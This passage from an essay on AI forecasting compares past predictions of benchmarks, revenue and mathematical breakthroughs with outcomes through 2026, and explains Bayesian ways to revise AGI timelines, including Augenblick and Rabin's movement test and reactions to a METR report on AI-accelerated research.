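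The typical forecaster in both groups failed to beat either of two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

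### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The LEAP panel and the respondents to an AI Digest survey made their forecasts later, after ChatGPT had shown how fast AI could improve. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed a self-selected group of 421 people around the start of 2025. Nearly three quarters of them had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI helped score their answers. The most useful scorecard for LEAP is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), written by one of its panellists.

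| What they forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing real software problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
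| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, for LEAP | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% within weeks of the survey |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

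The AI Digest group predicted benchmark scores well. Its forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and somewhat too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use.

LEAP's members consistently underestimated the speed of progress. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, yet AI passed it within months, and by September 2026 AI had almost reached the 97% he expected in 2030. Oddly, the AI Digest group had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later did for the end of 2026, though the surveys may have counted scores differently. Still, AI Digest's self-selected enthusiasts seem to have understood this benchmark better than LEAP's panel, which was chosen for its balance.

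The programming result looks even worse for LEAP, though the benchmark was tiny. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added only two problems that no model had solved before. AI had clearly improved, but by less than "five years in a few weeks" suggests.

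Revenue is harder to dismiss than benchmark scores, because it measures what customers pay for. The AI Digest group underestimated it by almost half, even though its members were among the people most convinced that AI would advance quickly. The error came partly from the survey form, which gave current annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

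Some graders may also have judged a revenue forecast too early. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also declined to count it as a success. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion. The graders therefore marked him down a few months too soon if he meant the whole industry, but he was still wrong if he meant a single company, since Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September.

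### A proof 28 years early

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Hardly anyone else did much better. Todd, who expected rapid progress, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw this wave of new mathematics, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

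In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate the difference between "grind", the steady work that managers can schedule, and "insight", which they can't. They argued that nobody could say when someone would prove it, although they took its age as a sign that a proof wasn't imminent. They were right that nobody could predict the date, but their distinction has held up less well, because companies obtained the insight partly by grinding, with more computers and more training.

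Someone with a median of 2054 could reasonably have given such an early proof a 5% or 10% chance. The miss is convincing because forecasts of the Olympiad, MATH and FrontierMath results, made by different forecasters in different years, missed in the same direction.

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusual because it specified many measurable events in advance and its authors then checked them. They express the result as a pace. If an event that the scenario placed 12 months after its start takes 16 months, the pace is 75% of the scenario's.

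AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. Its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 came true roughly on time, including that coding agents would work more like employees and that personal assistants would be available but little used.

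The result depends a good deal on the choice of average. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the predictions were averaged first within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, since SWE-bench had been one of the slower results. The scenario's predictions for mid-2026 were also its least accurate so far. As far as the authors knew, China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort. Leading American companies had not become secure against criminal hackers and hostile insiders. The largest numerical miss was on public concern, which had barely changed in the survey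 used to measure it.

*AI 2027* has been one of the better forecasts, even though nearly everything in it happened later than predicted, because most people's expectations in April 2025 were much further off. At three quarters of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60% of its pace, in early 2028. The scenario was too slow in some respects. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, far below Anthropic's actual figure.

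The assessment of AI's contribution to AI research has changed the most. In both gradings it was well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. METR then examined Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that, if METR's estimates are right, acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Nine days later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027. The scenario's record on its most important prediction therefore depends on METR's single investigation, which has wide margins of error.

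The leaders of AI companies have a reputation for hype, and some of their predictions deserve it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as a success, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

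Todd judges the leaders much more kindly. He writes that anyone would have done pretty well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger records whether a forecast met its deadline and Todd asks how late it was. Programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents at about the time Altman's deadline passed. Hospitals still need radiologists five years after Hinton's deadline, but a count of misses treats the two forecasts alike.

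A count also depends on which forecasts it includes. The Ledger picks "the loudest", which are probably bolder than average. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and reports 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its higher success rate may reflect better forecasting or safer predictions. Without stated probabilities, we can't tell whether 48% is a good result.

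Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than the company leaders did. The leaders' forecasts of capabilities and revenue up to late 2026 have been closer to what happened, partly because the leaders could see unreleased models and decide what to build next. Those advantages help less with a forecast of 2035.

### The economy stayed normal

Forecasts of large economic effects would mostly have been too fast. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. So far they have been right about GDP and employment. The AI Digest group expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

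Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expect. The mathematics and the GDP figures fit this pattern. Revenue doesn't, because it grew faster than either camp expected, and businesses presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. The use of AI at work doesn't entirely fit either, because most LEAP forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

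These can all be true because the economy is so large. Companies can spend $100 billion a year on AI, and that is still a small fraction of one per cent of world output. So someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2070 could both have correctly forecast a normal economy in 2026, which makes such forecasts weak evidence that the economy will be normal in 2032.

### Why hopeful dates come early

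People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a habit psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that managers estimate a project's length quite well as long as they aren't directly involved in it. AI researchers who forecast AGI's arrival usually are directly involved, which may be one reason they underestimate how many breakthroughs are still needed.

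Company leaders also have a financial incentive to predict early dates, which attract investors and staff. That is a reason to check their forecasts rather than ignore them. In 2025 and 2026, people with a large financial interest were a little early, while many forecasters with no stake were years late.

Survey results also depend on who responds, and enthusiasts are probably more likely to take part. The AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media, and three quarters of its respondents gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This kind of selection should make forecasts too early, so it can't explain why the ESPAI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. If anything, it makes their error more surprising. Perhaps most academic specialists knew more about the field's past disappointments than about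 the leading companies' plans.

### Why cautious dates come late

Several forecasters have explained their own misses, most often by saying that they expected a faster trend to slow down again. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the acceleration since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains how Cotra arrived at a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. At the long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year, the horizon would grow from five hours to somewhat less than 20 by December. Cotra raised that slightly in case the recent trend was faster. A doubling time of four months would have meant three doublings in the year and a horizon of 40 hours, which Cotra thought AI had only a one-in-five chance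 of exceeding. A month later, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours.

LEAP's forecast looks like the same mistake in a purer form. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, and the year had 8.4 months left. A doubling time of seven months gives

$$1.5\times 2^{8.4/7}\approx 3.4\text{ hours}$$

which is exactly the median expert's answer. A doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours. The experts may have reached 3.4 by some other route, but the typical answer was what they would have got by extending the 2019–2025 trend and ignoring the recent one.

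Even people who follow the data closely can underestimate the pace of progress. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated with a doubling time of 170 days, or about five and a half months, and concluded that AI was four years from reliably completing month-long tasks. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the actual doubling time of the 50%-success horizon in 2025 at roughly three and a half months. It also described successive models from two companies that exceeded Greenblatt's expectations.

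It can be reasonable to expect a return to the old trend, because many spurts fade. Someone who had assumed in 2022 that climate technology would keep accelerating, for example, would have forecast badly. The error was to keep expecting a return after two years of faster progress.

Another mistake is to measure progress on benchmarks in percentage points. Scores usually follow an S-curve, staying near zero for a long time, rising steeply through the middle and flattening out near 100%. The logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of questions answered correctly, tends to rise steadily. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 19%, but Todd had been treating it as more like one from 10% to 12%.

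Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the choice of curve and starting point. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line for nine months gives 70% in September 2026. Continuing at a steady pace along an S-curve gives 91%, much closer to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by the end of December 2024. Starting from there, the straight line gives 53% and the S-curve 55%, both far too low.

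The same curve can make people too optimistic near the top. Some of the AI Digest group expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to their ceiling of around 90%, because scores usually climb fast on the steep part of the curve. But the best model was already at 72%, where each further point takes more improvement than it did in the middle.

A few errors had more specific causes. Some of the AI Digest group assumed that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, and others didn't extend the existing trend. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, which it did. They were probably right that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but they hadn't expected it to give so much help to people with only basic training.

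### Are AGI dates too late as well?

If forecasters have been too slow about nearly every AI benchmark, that might suggest their AGI dates are too late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes a similar argument, which it calls naive: the AI Digest group was about right on benchmarks for 2025, so perhaps its median date of 2030 for human-level AI is about right too.

Within that group, however, people who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than people who expected it by then, though the difference could easily be chance. In the XPT, too, accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about long-term risks.

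When AI solves a benchmark earlier than forecast, it may be more capable than the forecaster thought, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. But the benchmark may instead have required less general ability than the forecaster thought, in which case the early result mostly shows that the benchmark was a poor measure of AGI.

AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably shows that forecasts erred in both directions. ESPAI's 2023 respondents forecast HLMI for 2047, several years before the next round's respondents expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. Researchers apparently thought a great proof would be about as hard as doing everything people do. AI then produced the proof while it still couldn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own office work. Someone who had expected a great proof to mean that AGI was practically here was wrong about how the two are connected,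 and shouldn't now bring their AGI date forward by the full 28 years.

One question's error ratio is too little evidence for rescaling other forecasts, and doing so would give strange results. The researchers' forecast wait for a major proof was about fifteen times too long. Dividing LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI by fifteen would put AGI in early 2028. Applying the same method to the XPT's climate forecasts, where progress was slower than expected, would move clean hydrogen decades into the future.

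The track record is better evidence about very low probabilities than about medians. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 and 7.2% to the MMLU score, and both happened. In the same months, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. If AI events that superforecasters consider very unlikely keep happening, there is little reason to take their 1% literally, and a figure closer to the experts' 9% seems easier to defend.

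A median of 2050 is harder to test in this way. It depends on whether AI will manage long, messy work in every occupation, and no benchmark on the list can settle whether expecting that to take decades is too cautious. The most relevant evidence would be early forecasting errors on questions about that kind of work, such as how many whole jobs AI can do without help. So far, forecasters have been too slow on revenue, slightly too slow on the use of AI at work, and roughly right on employment.

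## How a timeline should change with new evidence

Each time AI beats a forecast or falls short of one, the forecaster has to decide how far to move the rest of their timeline. Probability theory gives an exact answer, Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

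Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress has a 20% chance of being fast and an 80% chance of being slow, then sees a result that is four times as likely if progress is fast (a likelihood ratio of 4). The odds of fast progress go from 1:4 to 1:1, so its probability rises to 50%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, the overall chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 24% to 45%.

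### A year without AGI

A timeline should also change when nothing happens. Take a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance this year and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If the year ends without AGI, the first 10 points are gone. The 40 points for the later years are now 40 out of 90, so the chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 44%. In general, if $F(t)$ is the forecast probability of arrival by date $t$, and date $s$ passes without AGI, the new probability is

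$$\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$$

Eli Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had almost the same numbers, with 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. If June 2027 passes without one and he learns nothing else, his probability for January 2030 should also fall from 50% to 44%. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast was narrower, with 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. If November 2027 passes without one and he learns nothing else, his probability for April 2030 should fall from 90% to 80%.

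A forecaster who still says 50% after the quiet year is acting as if they had seen evidence for AGI with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. There may well have been such evidence, but the forecaster should be able to say what it was.

A year without AGI also lowers the probability of the fast world. If AGI had a 30% chance of arriving that year in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one, that probability falls from 20% to 16%.

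Saying "twenty years away" every year can be consistent with all this. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always have a median twenty years ahead. But their probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, such as 2040, has to fall with each year that passes without it.

### Predicting the next revision

The forecaster who gives AGI 50% by 2030 knows in advance which way the forecast will probably move. There is a 90% chance that it falls to 44% and a 10% chance that AGI arrives and it goes to 100%. The average is

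$$0.9\times 44.4\%+0.1\times 100\%=50\%$$

which is today's forecast. This always holds for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If they average their possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, they get their present belief.

A forecaster can reasonably expect their next revision to go in a particular direction, although people often assume otherwise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in an essay on predictable updating that a likely small move one way can balance an unlikely large move the other way. But someone who expects the next AI model to bring their AGI date forward, and can think of nothing that might push it back by enough to compensate, should bring the date forward now.

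The same rule limits large changes. The chance that a probability ever grows $x$-fold is at most $1/x$. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should therefore be at least 75% sure that no evidence will ever raise their estimate to 20%, and many people with low estimates probably aren't that sure.

The estimated probability of a feared event can be likely to rise even when the event itself is unlikely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat has an 80% chance of approaching a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so a mile ahead. Their chance of dying is 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but only slightly dangerous can likewise expect to grow more worried. But the increase in the example is only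 two percentage points, so a jump to 50% would need another explanation.

Carlsmith thinks people often make such jumps because distant events don't feel real. He had expected language models to improve quickly and was still shaken when he used the new ones. Writing before GPT-6 existed, he imagined someone who was 80% sure it would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 was scary smart and 10% if it wasn't, so their overall estimate should already be 42%. If they instead say 10% and jump to 50% when GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they are reacting to something they had predicted.

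Forecasters can check a timeline for this mistake by imagining that the model they expect next year is already out and asking what AGI date they would then give. Their imagined reaction could be the biased one, just as a nervous flyer can predict that the plane will feel more dangerous than it is once they are on board. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then.

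### A test for too much movement

An outsider can check whether forecasters revise too much without knowing what evidence they saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), two economists compare how much a belief moves with how much more certain it becomes. If $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ are successive probabilities for one event, then

$$\text{movement}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2$$

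$$\text{reduction in uncertainty}=\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

If a forecaster starts with sound probabilities and follows Bayes' rule, the movement in their forecast should equal, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. Here movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise, while someone who becomes very sure after barely changing their forecast is probably giving too much weight to their first impression.

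Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 50% and then to 90%.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Whole path | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The forecaster moved more than three times as much as the gain in certainty would suggest. But one such path doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake, because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. Someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads starts at 25%, rises to 50% after a head, then drops to 0% after a tail. The movement is 0.31 and the reduction in uncertainty is only 0.19, even though the person made no mistake. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single forecast that starts at 20% would need a total movement of about 2.2 before an observer could be 95% confident that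 something was wrong.

The test works better on many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market showed almost no excess movement after the economists removed very rapid fluctuations.

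The test misses some errors. A step that starts at exactly 50% always has equal movement and reduction, so the larger step in the table adds nothing to the difference. Forecasters who always started at 50% and always moved to 75% would pass, even though their revisions would be predictable.

### From 2070 to 2033

The median forecast for Metaculus's stronger test moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The movement test can't be used to judge whether that change was too large, because it relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, and dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, there is some situation in which a perfectly rational person would almost certainly produce it. The Metaculus figures are medians, and a rational person's median doesn't even have to stay the same on average.

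The change is easier to judge as rough probabilities. If the 2020 forecasters gave AGI the same chance every year, a median fifty years away implies about a 16% chance by 2033. Six years without AGI should have lowered that to about 9%. By early 2026 the forecast chance was 50%, which implies that the evidence in between had a combined likelihood ratio of about ten. That seems modest for a period that included ChatGPT, reasoning models and the first really useful coding agents. If the 2020 forecasters had given only a 5% chance by 2033, the change would be much harder to justify, because a tenfold rise should happen at most one time in ten.

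Metaculus also has different users now, so part of the shift may come from new people joining.

Individual forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts using roughly similar definitions. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

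A round trip like this adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Going from 30% to 20% and back, for example, adds 0.02 of movement. These forecasters were watching the same models, so their paths are closer to one example than to a dozen, but there are other reasons to suspect overreaction. Wiblin points out that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend of AI abilities, yet the public treated it as a massive flop. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Several years of results above forecast are strong evidence, unlike a single on-trend model.

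At the end of FutureSearch's article, its author feels fairly sure which way the next revision will go and treats that as a reason to revise now. By Carlsmith's argument, it is a reason only if the expected revision isn't offset by a smaller chance of a larger revision in the other direction.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind more carefully than almost anyone. The table gives the medians of its two longest-serving forecasters.

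| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI or an intelligence explosion | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The first and last rows use different milestones from the rest, so they aren't directly comparable with them. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. That alone doesn't show that each revision was too small, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

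In April, the group's main reason for the change was faster progress in coding. Both forecasters had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months for METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept saying that automated research was close. If nobody at the companies had believed they could automate coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so by Bayes' rule the fact that some do believe it is at least weak evidence in favour. It is only weak because some would probably say so whether or not it was true.

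The August revision was small. The November revision was much larger, and METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for it. SAR includes an Automated Coder, so Lifland's median date for that easier milestone must have shifted earlier by about two years in less than three months.

### Keeping the runs that fit

Lifland and colleagues got their median SAR date of February 2027 by keeping the AI Futures Model's inputs the same and discarding every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026.

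This applies Bayes' rule by deleting the runs that don't fit the evidence. Each date's new probability is the share of the remaining runs with that date. But few runs could remain, because the chance of so large a speed-up was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'.

Filtering on the figure treats it as certain. Suppose a forecaster gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and METR was four times as likely to report it if it was real as if it wasn't. The forecaster should then raise that chance to 14%. An increase to 50% would require the report to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real, and an increase to 90% would require it to be 216 times as likely.

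A surprise of this size is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought such a speed-up had a 20% chance of happening if the model was wrong. The speed-up should then raise the forecaster's probability that the model is wrong from 10% to 36%. If it is wrong, the runs that match the speed-up may do so for the wrong reasons and predict the next year badly.

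Lifland and colleagues took both problems fairly seriously. They looked for explanations of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion, and they didn't simply adopt February 2027 as their own forecast.

### How far one report should move a forecast

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't work out the likelihood ratio of METR's finding themselves. They can only judge how often METR would have reached the same conclusion if AI's contribution had been small. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

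The best reason to trust the conclusion is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's investigators were as surprised as many other readers by how much AI was accelerating research. A finding that contradicts investigators' expectations is stronger evidence than one that confirms them, because any bias would probably have pushed the other way.

Estimates of AI's contribution have also been very unstable. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the AI Futures Project's first grading of *AI 2027* put the boost from AI at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date, and that nine months later METR's report put it ahead of schedule. Some of that change is surely real, but when an estimate moves this much, the latest value probably has a large error too.

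METR's report was a good reason to bring dates forward, but a two-year move is harder to justify from the published part alone. Lifland and colleagues also cited other evidence, and a reader who trusts METR's judgement of the private data can reasonably move their dates further than one who doesn't.

### Who moved and who didn't

Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

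Patel's reasons included METR's report and OpenAI's data on its own researchers, where the heaviest tenth of AI users went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. His most interesting reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI was unreliable at four-digit addition. By 2026 it was solving famous open problems, mostly through extreme persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. It did this without showing much ability to come up with deep new questions.

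Patel thinks this kind of work is even more valuable in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method trains a better model, which they can measure. He still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities, and says GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. But he changed his mind about how long that will last, because automated researchers might soon find the missing abilities.

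The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence about AGI only for someone who accepts the comparison. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague aims into measurements that a model can't cheat on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are sensible tests of general learning, but they don't fully answer Wu, because a model could improve on both and still be poor at managing a long, messy project.

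Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, was less persuaded by the same developments. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Their disagreement is smaller than the dates make it look. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would move a forecaster from 20% to 50%, and both men agreed that the difference wasn't huge.

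Mowshowitz updated little, for the opposite reason. AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major revision in November was probably wise to, but had made a mistake earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted version, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

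These reactions are less contradictory than they look. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four moves one person from 20% to 50%, but another from 80% to only 94%. But Mowshowitz is a little hard on those who waited, because an outside investigation should count for more than a company's statements about itself.

### Writing down what would count

Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance what would change their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Prize Problems. Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared, and complains that people keep replacing each test AI passes with a new one.

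Replacing a test can be reasonable if it turns out to need less general ability than people had assumed, as chess did. But someone who wrote down beforehand how likely each result was in a fast world and in a slow one can't later dismiss the result as irrelevant. The table starts from a 20% chance of the fast world and uses made-up probabilities for three events by the end of 2027.

| Event | Chance in fast world | Chance in slow world | Fast world if it happens | Fast world if it doesn't |
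|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a coding test | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Outside investigators find that AI has doubled the pace of research at a second company | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| AI runs a small business at a profit for a year without help | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

A new coding record would get the most attention online, but it should barely change a timeline because it is nearly certain whether AGI is near or far off. A year without any new record would be far more informative.

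The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* collected forecasts of this kind in 2025. Its median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and its median superforecaster gave 8%. Experts thought the tripling would become more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though METR (2025) notes that some superforecasters were much more sceptical. To move from 20% to above 50%, an expert must think the panel is more than four times as likely to reach that verdict if the acceleration happens than if it doesn't. They must also have given that verdict less than a 40% chance, or their original 20% was too low.

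Applying even a written threshold takes judgment. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which means roughly a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. The company said in a securities filing that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Lifland and colleagues checked their result with several simpler methods. Extrapolating staff estimates of their own speed-up gave SAR in mid-2028, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much research AI had automated gave late 2027, and a method based on capability scores gave July or December 2027. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but these methods rely heavily on information from one company over much the same months. Four separate pieces of evidence,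 each with a likelihood ratio of four, would raise a 20% forecast to 98%, but if METR's finding and these three results are really one piece of evidence, the forecast should rise only to 50%. Patel's reasons overlap too, since METR's report and the data on how much research Claude leads both come from inside Anthropic.

Finally, a forecast should allow for errors in the model behind it. The AI Futures Project bases its overall views only partly on its modelling, and in August its forecasters adjusted the results by hand. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% because that seemed overconfident. Lifland also moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes.

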